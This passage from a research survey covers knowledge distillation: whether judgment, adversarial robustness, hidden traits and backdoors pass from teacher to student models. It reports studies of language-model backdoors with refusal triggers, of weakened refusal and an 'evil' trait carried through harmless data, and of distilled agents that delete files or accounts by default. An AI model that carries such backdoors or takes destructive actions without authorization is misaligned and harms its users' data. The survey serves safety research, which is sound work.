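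AligNet cannot show whether a model's internal representations contain more of its judgment than its answers do. In an odd-one-out task, the answer is computed directly from dot products between the vectors that training matches, so matching representations is effectively the same as distilling outputs. The two methods differ only when there are further layers between the representation and the answer.

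### Gains in accuracy and robustness

Better agreement with people also improved performance on ordinary vision tasks. The researchers froze each student and trained a linear classifier on its features. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which test a classifier on subgroups missing from its training data, such as poodles when the training dogs were all Dalmatians.

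On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers had misclassified, Muttenthaler and colleagues report gains of up to 9.5 percentage points, with an average of 5.6. Gains were smaller on artificially corrupted images (1.8 points) and artistic renditions (1.4 points), and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger student, gained almost nothing on these kinds of tests and sometimes lost accuracy. These tests don't measure adversarial robustness, since no attacker had altered the ImageNet-A photographs.

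Human judgment accounted for little of the improvement in one-shot accuracy. Students of the unaligned teacher did nearly as well, and the human data added a small but statistically significant gain. Some students beat their own teacher on one of the four BREEDS benchmarks, which the researchers take as suggestive evidence that the human data mattered. This evidence is weak, because the students also kept whatever they had learned in their own pretraining.

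A student with random starting weights shows more clearly what the AligNet labels teach. After training only on AligNet triplets, it nearly matched the pretrained students on human odd-one-out choices and equalled them on two of the BREEDS benchmarks. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP-B. A student can apparently learn what people find similar without learning to recognise things nearly as well as a pretrained model does.

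### Judgments that language models hold but don't write down

Developers often use a large language model as a judge, prompting it to grade other models' answers. Smaller models are cheaper but often write poor grades. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied attention transfer, asked in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* whether small models' activations contain better judgments than the grades the models write. They call their approach Representation-as-a-Judge.

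An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and a science benchmark, GPQA. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, graded each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The researchers then gave the grading prompts to four small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They saved the activations at every layer, pooled them over the tokens and compressed them to 50 dimensions. They trained probes on the results to predict DeepSeek's grades, without changing the small models.

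The scores below are weighted F1 scores, in percent, for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH. "High or low" means predicting whether the grade was at least 4.

| Quality | Written grade, 1–5 | Probe, 1–5 | Written, high or low | Probe, high or low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the question | 22.0 | 58.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 |
| Logic | 15.1 | 59.1 | 51.3 | 83.7 |
| Informativeness | 18.3 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 85.5 |
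| Fluency | 21.5 | 61.0 | 50.7 | 92.7 |
| Factuality | 18.4 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 73.4 |

The researchers balanced the five grades, so random guessing would score about 20% on the full scale. The written grades are therefore close to chance, while the probes recover a good part of DeepSeek's grading from the same model reading the same prompt. Across all the models and benchmarks, probes scored between 36% and 65% on the full scale, and between 64% and 96% when they only had to tell high grades from low ones.

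These results are weaker than they look. Always answering "low" would score about 45% on the easier task. The probes were also trained on DeepSeek's grades, while the small models had to infer its standards from the prompt. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on the same grades is a fairer comparison, but it mostly failed, several times scoring about the same as always answering "low". That may be due more to a lack of data, with typically fewer than 100 examples per grade, than to any advantage of activations. Some test sets are also tiny. The one for fluency on MATH had about 27 items, so one answer changes the score by nearly 4 points.

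The bigger problem is that the probes do much worse on a new dataset. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B probes on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, and vice versa. Scores on the high-or-low task fell from 72–93% to 24–63%. Li and colleagues call the new scores comparable to the original results, but only four of the ten clearly beat answering "low" every time. A probe that detected quality in general should have transferred better, so much of what these probes detect may be specific to one benchmark.

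The target was also DeepSeek's judgment rather than people's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 language-model judges with human raters on tests in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another as much as people do, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with each other. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. A probe trained on DeepSeek's grades could therefore be learning blind spots that many models share. The risk is probably greater for fluency than for the logic of a mathematical solution.

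*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) had already proposed reading judgments from a model's hidden states to choose among several answers.

### Small models can sometimes say it

Small models do not always give poor written grades. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested the same four models on an easier task. Each model saw a question, a solution and the reference answer, and had to write whether the solution was right. In their better setting, the four models were correct between 66% and 87% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B scored 43% with a one-word verdict and 66% when it could reason first.

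Accuracy can overstate a judge's ability when most solutions are correct. On GSM8K, a judge that approved every solution would have scored about 89%. Still, the models could evidently express some judgments when they had a reference to compare against.

Judging also involves more than one skill. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, was the best of the 16 judges at right-or-wrong verdicts but ranked ninth at grading conversations from 1 to 5, where the related model Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first. A student model could plausibly learn one of these skills without the other, so a single test of judgment wouldn't be enough.

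### Nobody seems to have compared the two ways of copying a judge

Representation-as-a-Judge reads a model's internal representations but doesn't train another model to match them. It suggests that internal matching might beat output distillation when the teacher's activations encode a judgment that its outputs don't express. A student trained on Qwen3-1.7B's written grades would mostly learn noise. Perfectly matching that model's activations would give the student the better judgments encoded there, but it would still have to learn to express them.

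A search of papers from 2025 onward, which was not exhaustive, found no direct comparison of hidden-state matching with output distillation for judges or for reward models, which score answers to guide another model's training. The work it did find copies outputs:

- *SAGE* (2026) distills a judge based on OpenAI's o3 into a student with 8 billion parameters for grading search results, and checks the student against human grades. The student costs about a ninetieth as much to run as its teacher.
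- *Z-Reward* (2026) uses a teacher that reasons before it scores. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each score without writing out any reasoning.
- *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) trains a small model to predict a judge's scores for videos of robots, which cuts the time per video from 2.8 seconds to about 20 milliseconds.
- *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025) trains a reward model on a teacher's labels of which answers are correct.

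Copying outputs can also teach a model how confident to be. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains language-model judges to reproduce the spread of human opinion on each item instead of a single verdict, much as AligNet does with its soft labels. This brought the judges' probabilities closer to the distribution of human opinion than training on single verdicts did, without reducing accuracy.

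One obvious reason for the preference for outputs is that outside developers can buy o3's answers but can't see its activations. Developers can see the activations of models with public weights, and hidden-state matching for language models is an active field. *MTA* (2026), for instance, matches words in the lower layers and phrases in the higher ones, but it is meant as a general method of compression.

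The missing experiment would not be hard to run. It needs a judge with public weights and two students trained on the same examples, one to match the judge's score probabilities and the other to match its hidden states as well. Comparing the students' scores with human ratings on an unfamiliar dataset would show whether matching the hidden states helped. A third student, matched to the judge model as it was before it learned to judge, would serve as a control, like AligNet's unaligned teacher. It would show whether any gain came from the judgment or just from matching a larger model.

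## Whether robustness and weaknesses come across

AligNet's tests involved no attacker, so they don't show whether a student copies its teacher's resistance to attacks, its particular weaknesses, or both. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from image classifiers, where weaknesses partly pass to the student by accident, but robustness passes much less reliably unless the training aims for it.

### Inheriting properties by accident

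Ojha and colleagues used ImageNet to test whether students inherit their teachers' vulnerability to attack, comparing distilled students with independent ones, which had no teacher. They tried output distillation, hints at a middle layer, and contrastive matching near the output. They then altered 5,000 test images with iterative FGSM, an attack that uses the teacher's weights to repeatedly nudge the pixels in the direction that most increases the teacher's error. The attack changed about 85% of each teacher's answers.

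With a convolutional teacher (ResNet50) and a smaller convolutional student (ResNet18), images that fooled the teacher also fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. Networks trained on the same data therefore already share much of their vulnerability, and distillation adds 4 to 8 percentage points. Two other convolutional pairs showed the same pattern. As a control, the researchers built images to fool an unrelated network, and these fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. This suggests that distillation passed on weaknesses specific to the teacher rather than making the students more fragile in general.

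Useful properties can pass to the student in the same way. In another experiment, Ojha and colleagues trained the teacher on images with randomly altered colours, while the students saw only the normal ones. They then measured how often each network gave an image and its recoloured copy the same label. The teacher scored 92.5%, the independent student 71.3%, the output-distilled student 82.1% and the contrastive student 79.5%. Students of a teacher without the colour training scored considerably lower, so the gain came from what this teacher had learned. Matching a middle layer had little effect, but the effect grew when the matched layer was closer to the output.

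A student can also inherit its teacher's bias. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify gender from photographs of faces, using a training set that made it less accurate for one racial group. A student trained independently on a different set was about equally accurate for every group. Distillation on that second set raised the student's overall accuracy, but it helped the group the teacher was biased against less, which left the student less accurate for that group than for others.

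### Why a student might copy responses it never saw

A student can learn how its teacher responds to recoloured images without seeing either the images or the responses. Ojha and colleagues explain this through the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one answer to another. The teacher's probabilities indicate both which side of the boundary an input is on and how far away it is, while a label gives only the side.

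The argument is exact for a linear classifier with score w · x + b. If x has m dimensions, w and b contain m + 1 unknown numbers. Labels give only inequalities, which many boundaries satisfy, but each teacher score gives an equation, so the scores on m + 1 suitably varied inputs (three points in two dimensions) determine w and b completely. The student then matches the teacher on every input, including those it never saw.

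That guarantee does not extend to deep networks, so Ojha and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained the teacher on grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, but trained the students only on the grey ones. They then measured how much the students' decision regions overlapped with the teacher's. On coloured digits, the overlap was 0.42 for an independent student, 0.67 with output distillation, 0.80 with hints and 0.47 with contrastive matching. Hints did best, although they had done little for colour invariance on ImageNet. The teacher and students had the same architecture here, which may have helped.

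Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was weak. Images built to fool a Vision Transformer fooled its distilled ResNet18 students no more often than independent ones, and colour invariance improved less with a transformer teacher. Ojha and colleagues suspect that current methods cannot overcome the differences between the architectures. The boundary account may explain this, since matching the teacher on the training images determines the student's behaviour on other images only if both networks generalise in similar ways, and a transformer and a convolutional network may not.

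### How much actually gets through

Ojha and colleagues also discuss a finding that seems to contradict theirs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that distilled students agreed with their teachers on test images only slightly more than independent students did. Ojha and colleagues saw the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they point out that an independent student already agrees with the teacher on at least 75% of those, which leaves little room for improvement. There is more room on unfamiliar kinds of image, and some methods raised agreement from 12% to 30% or more on pictures reduced to their edges.

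Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, 2025, revised 2026) tested the doubt with stricter controls and more than 4,000 trained models. In most of their experiments, the student had the teacher's architecture and the same starting weights, so in principle it could become an exact copy. The controls were a network trained without a teacher on the same data in a different order, and a "random control" student whose teacher gave every class equal probability and so conveyed no information.

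The table gives percentages for four of their experiments. Each figure is the best result across the weights tried for the teacher's signal. "Disagreement" is how often the model's top answer differs from the teacher's.

| Experiment | Disagreement: no teacher | Distilled | Random control | Accuracy: no teacher | Distilled | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, augmented teacher | 19.6 | 13.6 | 19.5 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
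| Speech commands | 14.4 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 87.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Shakespeare text | 24.6 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 26.4 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 68.4 |

Distillation moved the students closer to their teachers in all four experiments. But in the first two, an uninformative teacher improved accuracy even more, so a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a student has learned anything specific from its teacher. In some other experiments, such as TinyImageNet with an ordinary teacher, distillation barely increased agreement with the teacher.

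Where students moved closer to their teachers, they mostly copied the teachers' mistakes. In the Shakespeare experiment, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points on characters the teacher predicted wrongly, but by only a little over 2 points on those it predicted correctly. The loss function partly explains this, because it pulls the student's probability for a wrong class toward α times the teacher's, where α is the weight on the teacher's signal. For example, if the teacher gives a wrong class a probability of 30% and α is 0.9, the student's target is 27%, rather than the zero it would be with the label alone.

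Part of the asymmetry is probably a ceiling effect, though. Independent students usually agree with the teacher where it is right, because they are right too, so agreement has more room to rise where the teacher is wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues reasonably call the pattern a safety concern, but it doesn't mean that distillation inherently transfers errors more readily than correct answers.

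They also trained a small language model to copy the teacher's activations after its fourth or fifth block. Matching the fifth block reduced disagreement with the teacher from 25.2% to 20.4%, and again agreement rose more on the teacher's errors. Matching the fourth reduced it only to 24.1%. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the baseline figures are identical to those for a half-width model in another experiment. Against the full-width baseline of 24.6%, matching the fourth block would have made almost no difference. The little direct evidence therefore suggests that matching internal activations doesn't filter out a teacher's mistakes.

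In a final experiment, the researchers planted a specific mistake by training a teacher on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", then distilled students from it. On test prompts ending in "th", independent models continued with "a" about 106 times, presumably in words such as "that", and with "e" about 665 times. With 90% of the weight on the teacher, students wrote "a" 436 times and "e" 344 times, close to the teacher's 454 and 285. When the weight was 10%, they wrote "a" 106 times, the same as the independent models.

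### Passing on robustness deliberately

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) asked whether a small network could learn robustness from a larger teacher network. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (a radius of 8/255). The robust teachers had been through adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly label images that an attack has just altered.

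Their method, ARD, trains the student on

L = KL(s(x + δ), t(x))

where s and t are the output probabilities of student and teacher, softened by a temperature, and δ is a perturbation chosen to make the student err. The teacher sees the clean image while the student sees the attacked one, so the student learns to answer as the teacher would have if nobody had tampered with the picture. For harder datasets, the researchers added a term for the true labels.

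Their experiments with a small student, MobileNetV2, let us separate the teacher's contribution from that of the attacked images. The robust teacher in these experiments, a ResNet18, scored 44.5% under attack.

| Teacher | Images the student trained on | Student's accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0.0 |
| Robust | Clean | 38.2 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 44.6 |
| None, true labels only | Attacked | 46.9 |
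| Robust | Attacked | 50.2 |

In the second row, the student acquired most of its teacher's robustness without training on any attacked images. But this robustness was easily lost. When true labels received just 5% of the weight, robust accuracy fell to 9.7%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 76.9% to 91.6%. The choice of teacher also mattered. A much larger teacher with 56.6% robust accuracy produced a student with only 21.7%, and another with 45.8% produced a student with 5.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, almost no robustness transferred.

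Robustness transfers far more reliably when the student trains on attacked images. With ARD, the student of the 56.6% teacher reached 50.4%, and the CIFAR-100 student reached 27.6%, nearly matching its teacher's 28.4%. In the table above, the ARD student beat its teacher. Most of its robustness came from training on attacked images, though, since training on them with true labels and no teacher gave 46.9%. The robust teacher added about 3 points, and an ordinary teacher was slightly worse than using no teacher.

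### FARE and keeping an encoder's features in place

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to internal features, whereas ARD copies outputs. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and a matching caption similar vectors. Vision-language models such as LLaVA pass the image encoder's features to a language model, so an attacker who can disturb those features can control what the language model writes about a picture.

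Their method, FARE, starts from a copy of CLIP's image encoder and fine-tunes it on

L(x) = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of x

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. An attack first searches for the altered image z whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of the clean image. Training then pulls that embedding back. The clean image is itself one of the allowed choices of z, so a small loss also means that the encoder has barely changed on ordinary pictures. That is why the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the rest.

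Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound on how much the change can affect comparisons with text. For any caption with text vector ψ,

|cos(φ(x), ψ) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ)| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / max(‖φ(x)‖, ‖φ₀(x)‖)

If the original vector has length 10, the new vector is no longer than that, and the distance between them is 0.5, then no caption's similarity score can change by more than 0.1. The underlying inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also applies to the embedding of an attacked image.

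The main rival, TeCoA, uses labels to train CLIP, matching attacked ImageNet pictures to the names of their classes by cosine similarity. This leaves the encoder free to change how it represents anything outside those classes. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of vectors, but LLaVA uses the vectors without normalizing their length. The table compares versions trained at a radius of 4/255. The first three columns show average accuracy on 13 datasets other than ImageNet, and the last two show LLaVA's scores for captioning photographs, where higher is better.

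| Encoder | Clean (%) | Attacked at 2/255 (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 102.4 | 40.9 |

FARE preserves more of CLIP's usefulness and is at least as robust, although it still lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 points. It was particularly effective against attempts to make LLaVA write an exact sentence, such as "Sell your stocks". At each radius, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none succeeded with the FARE encoder in the table.

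The teacher in FARE is the original CLIP, which has no robustness. The student's robustness comes from the search for adversarial perturbations, while the teacher supplies only the features to preserve. On ImageNet, where TeCoA had labels, it was more robust than FARE, at 44.3% against 33.3% at the larger radius. This fits the ARD results, where true labels worked slightly better than a non-robust teacher. A fixed, non-robust target seems most useful for preserving abilities that have no labels.

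### Features from a robust teacher

The accuracies so far were measured against particular attacks, and a stronger attack might lower them. Certified robustness is stricter because it requires a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer. Networks trained for it usually lose a lot of accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tried to recover some of that accuracy by matching the features of an adversarially trained teacher.

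An exact search for the perturbation that moves the student's features furthest from the teacher's takes too much computation. An attack gives an estimate that may be too low, while interval arithmetic gives one that may be too high. Interval arithmetic starts with the range of values each pixel could take and works out, layer by layer, the range for each feature. The distillation loss adds up the worst squared error within each range. For example, if the teacher's value is 0.5 and the student's could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0, that feature contributes (1.0 − 0.5)² = 0.25. De Palma's method blends the two estimates and adds the result to an existing certified-training loss.

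On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. Ordinary accuracy rose more on two harder datasets, but at a radius of 8/255 certified accuracy hardly changed. The teacher could not have passed on certifiability, because the verifier could certify only 1.2% of its answers on the first 500 test images, compared with 64.4% of the student's. The student evidently got better features from the teacher and its provable robustness from its own training loss.

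De Palma also varied what the student had to match, with one run of each version at 2/255.

| Target for the student | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 79.5 | 63.5 |
| Robust teacher's last features, clean image | 81.6 | 64.6 |
| Robust teacher's last features, attacked image | 81.4 | 64.2 |
| Robust teacher's earlier features | 80.8 | 63.1 |
| Robust teacher's outputs | 80.6 | 63.7 |
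| Ordinary teacher's last features | 81.5 | 62.5 |

An ordinary teacher improved the student's ordinary accuracy as much as a robust one did, but it left certified accuracy lower than training without a teacher. Someone who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed this drop. Certified accuracy varied little across the six main runs, so the two-point gap between the robust and ordinary teachers is probably real. It is less certain that giving the teacher clean images works better than giving it attacked ones, since the advantage here is under half a point. At 8/255, attacked images gave higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that even a robust teacher may represent clean images better.

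The table is also a rare direct comparison of internal matching with output distillation. Matching features did about one point better on each measure, provided the features came from the last hidden layer.

### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

Goldblum and colleagues had found that a more robust teacher isn't always a better one. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) offer an explanation for cases where students match a teacher's output probabilities on attacked images. They start from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on new ones.

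Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each architecture in six different ways and looked for CIFAR-10 training images that every model of that architecture misclassified under attack, even at its best point in training. They found 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet18 and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. They call these images "robustly unlearnable", but larger networks can learn many of them, so whether an image is unlearnable depends on the architecture.

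Their theory uses a two-layer student and two robust features. The student can represent only one of them, and the other is the only useful feature in the unlearnable images. Let f and f_T be the student's and teacher's scores for the correct class, with positive values favouring that class. The gradient on f is σ(f) − σ(f_T), where σ converts a score to a probability. On an unlearnable image, the student starts near f = 0, or a probability of 0.5. If the teacher is also unsure, with a probability of 0.5, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If the teacher is confident, the gradient is about −0.5 and stays there, because the student can't use the image's useful feature to raise its score. Eventually the student memorises random noise in that image.

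Lee and Chung prove that, under both teachers, the student learns the feature it can represent. Its error under attack on new images then approaches zero with the unsure teacher but stays at roughly one half or more with the confident one, because an attacker can exploit the noise the student memorised. Both teachers are themselves robust, but the confident one relies on a feature the student can't represent.

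The proof makes strong assumptions, including total blindness to one feature and attacks during training that alter only the informative part of the image, but experiments with real networks agree with it fairly well. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, robust accuracy declined under a confident teacher and stayed steady under an uncertain one. They also compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one across five distillation methods. Under a strong set of attacks, the confident teacher's students averaged 40.7% accuracy and the uncertain teacher's students averaged 50.6%. Under a milder attack, robust accuracy had fallen from its peak by 7.2 points with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one.

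Across a larger collection of public models, teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to have students with lower robust accuracy. The teacher's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, on images that a reference model had failed to learn was a better predictor. Teachers that are unsure about these images may be less confident in general, so the correlation with entropy alone doesn't show that these images are responsible. The replacement experiment is better evidence that they are.

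### Conditions for transfer

Training on attacked images is the most reliable way to make the student robust. ARD, FARE and De Palma's method all search for harmful perturbations during training, and the one clear success without this step collapsed when true labels received even a small weight. A robust teacher adds a few points, provided the student can represent what the teacher relies on. FARE meets that condition by starting the student as a copy of its teacher, and De Palma's main experiments meet it by giving both models the same architecture. When De Palma tried a different, more robust teacher on another dataset, the student's certified accuracy fell from 27.4% to 26.1%. That teacher had trained for fewer epochs, so the mismatch between teacher and student may not be the only cause.

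Which layer is matched also matters. De Palma got worse results from matching an earlier layer than from matching the last one, and gives much the same reason as Ojha and colleagues did for hints, which is that the teacher's features constrain less of the student.

These methods also protect only against small changes to pixels, which is different from making a model behave safely. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on 40 harmful requests. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to 12 of them with the original encoder and 13 with FARE's. With an image designed to make it comply, at a radius of 16/255, those numbers rose to 24 and 15.

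## Whether safety behaviour, hidden traits and backdoors come across

Developers who distill a language model mostly want its skills. The original model, called the teacher, may also refuse dangerous requests, a behaviour the developers want to keep. It may also have an unsafe preference or a backdoor that they don't know about. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

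How much of the teacher's safety behaviour, hidden traits and backdoors reaches the student depends partly on whether the student is trained on the teacher's text, next-token probabilities or activations. Nearly all the experiments on language models use text or probabilities.

### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

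They also proved a theorem that explains why shared initial weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step Δ that lowers some loss, such as a penalty for not preferring owls. The student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs, on any inputs.

1. The teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
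2. If the student minimizes squared error, its step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The same J appears twice because the student has the teacher's starting weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) relies on this fact too in its own one-step derivation.
3. The overlap between the two steps is Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative.

Because Δ points in a direction that lowers the teacher's loss, to a first approximation the student's step can't raise that loss. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are about.

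Suppose a model has two weights, and its output rises by 1 per unit of the first and 0.5 per unit of the second. If the teacher's step is (0.2, 0.4), its output rises by 0.4, and with η = 1 the student moves by (0.4, 0.2). If the love of owls depends only on the second weight, the student has acquired half of it. But if the teacher's step is (0.4, −0.2), the student moves by (0.3, 0.15), so its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's. The theorem covers the objective the teacher trained on, but not necessarily the side effects of that training.

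It also covers only one step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports a longer training run on handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits with ten of its outputs. The student started from the same random weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match three spare outputs that did not represent digits. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's gradient had a positive cosine similarity with the gradient that would have taught it digits in 78% of steps, although the average was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the component of the student's gradient that lay along the digit-teaching gradient, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

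In language models, much of what a student picks up from its teacher seems to be a single vector. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured this vector as the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" causes in a model's residual stream. Fine-tuning on the teacher's number sequences shifted the student's activations in a closely aligned direction, so training on text alone had copied something internal. Undoing that shift in the student removed over half of the new preference, and removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

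This also helps explain why the teacher and student need a shared starting point, because the vector affects each model's choice of numbers differently. When the researchers steered another model, OLMo-3, with its own version of the vector, OLMo-3 got worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the teacher behaves like a random network when it writes the data, so only a student with the same weights can recover the bias from the patterns. However, Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

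A student model can also pick up weakened refusal from harmless text. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed refusal in teachers by altering their activations, then trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. The most heavily altered Qwen2.5-7B teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful requests and its student to 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered model. Llama-2 was more resistant, and its student still gave unsafe answers to only 5% of harmful requests when the teacher's rate had reached 45%.

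Training on more data can also make a student pick up more of its teacher's hidden traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), students of a teacher with an "evil" system prompt gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 off-task examples and 33.7% after 40,000. The control rate was 2.0%. A safety check on a small pilot run could easily miss a problem that appears at full scale.

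### An agent that learns to delete things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a harmful habit rather than a harmless preference for owls. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete a file or close an account, until it took such destructive actions by default. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "purge" and "wipe". Across three runs, the filter left 64, 245 and 127 plans.

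A fresh copy of Llama, the student, was trained on the surviving plans and then given 100 ambiguous tasks. In one, an account showed unusual login activity, and the student could delete it, suspend it or flag it for review. The student's first substantive action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Part of that increase came from the teacher's terse style rather than from anything it taught about deletion. Its plans were only about ten words long, which taught the student to act immediately. Students of two harmless teachers with the same style also became more destructive, reaching 16.4% when the teacher had learned random tasks and 6.9% when it had learned reversible actions. Dang and colleagues therefore built a second test, in which the tools actually ran and the agent could investigate before acting.

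| Agent | Destructive action first (%) | Episodes ending in destruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deletion-biased teacher | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The controls' first actions stayed close to the original model's while the biased student's did not, so a specific habit seems to have transferred. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the three training runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the single-turn test. Students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, destroying something the prompt had told them to protect in 0–3% of trials in nearly every setting.

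Better filtering didn't stop the transfer. A language model checked the plans for any hint of destruction and removed one of 1,200, and the average rate afterwards was 41.8%. The remaining plans were, if anything, more cautious than those of the reversible-action teacher. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself may create the signal, because the set of prompts that survive carries information about the teacher. But transfer also occurred with 14B and 32B models, where the filter kept most of the data, so this can't be the whole explanation.

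A Qwen student of the Llama teacher also became more destructive on average (25.5%, up from 16.2%), though one of its three runs fell well below the baseline. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) give better evidence that traits can pass between models that don't share a starting point. They trained versions of Qwen3-32B to accept or avoid risks to people in workplace dilemmas, then trained students from other model families on those versions' correct answers to ordinary, mostly scientific questions. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, chose the safer option in 51.5% of new dilemmas after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. Later preference training raised harm avoidance but did not erase the harm-accepting teacher's influence.

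This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer, not a necessary one. Compared with number sequences, explanations in English probably contain more hints that any model can use. But even with restricted off-task data, Dong and colleagues detected the teacher's trait in students from other model families, although the results were noisier. The trait was also fairly narrow, because the students showed no consistent pattern in complying with openly harmful requests.

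### Backdoors and output probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that backdoors behave differently. They trained two teacher models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, to answer normally but refuse whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Refusal is a safe stand-in for more harmful behaviour, and *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) also uses it this way. One trigger was an invented word, two were random numbers, and one combined the common words "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts.

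Each teacher then taught a student of its own size and a smaller one. The training data was either 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 general questions from a dataset called Dolly. Students trained either on the teacher's sampled text or on its probabilities for the 1,000 likeliest tokens at each position. The table shows how often the students refused prompts containing the common-word trigger.

| Student | Before (%) | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
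|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

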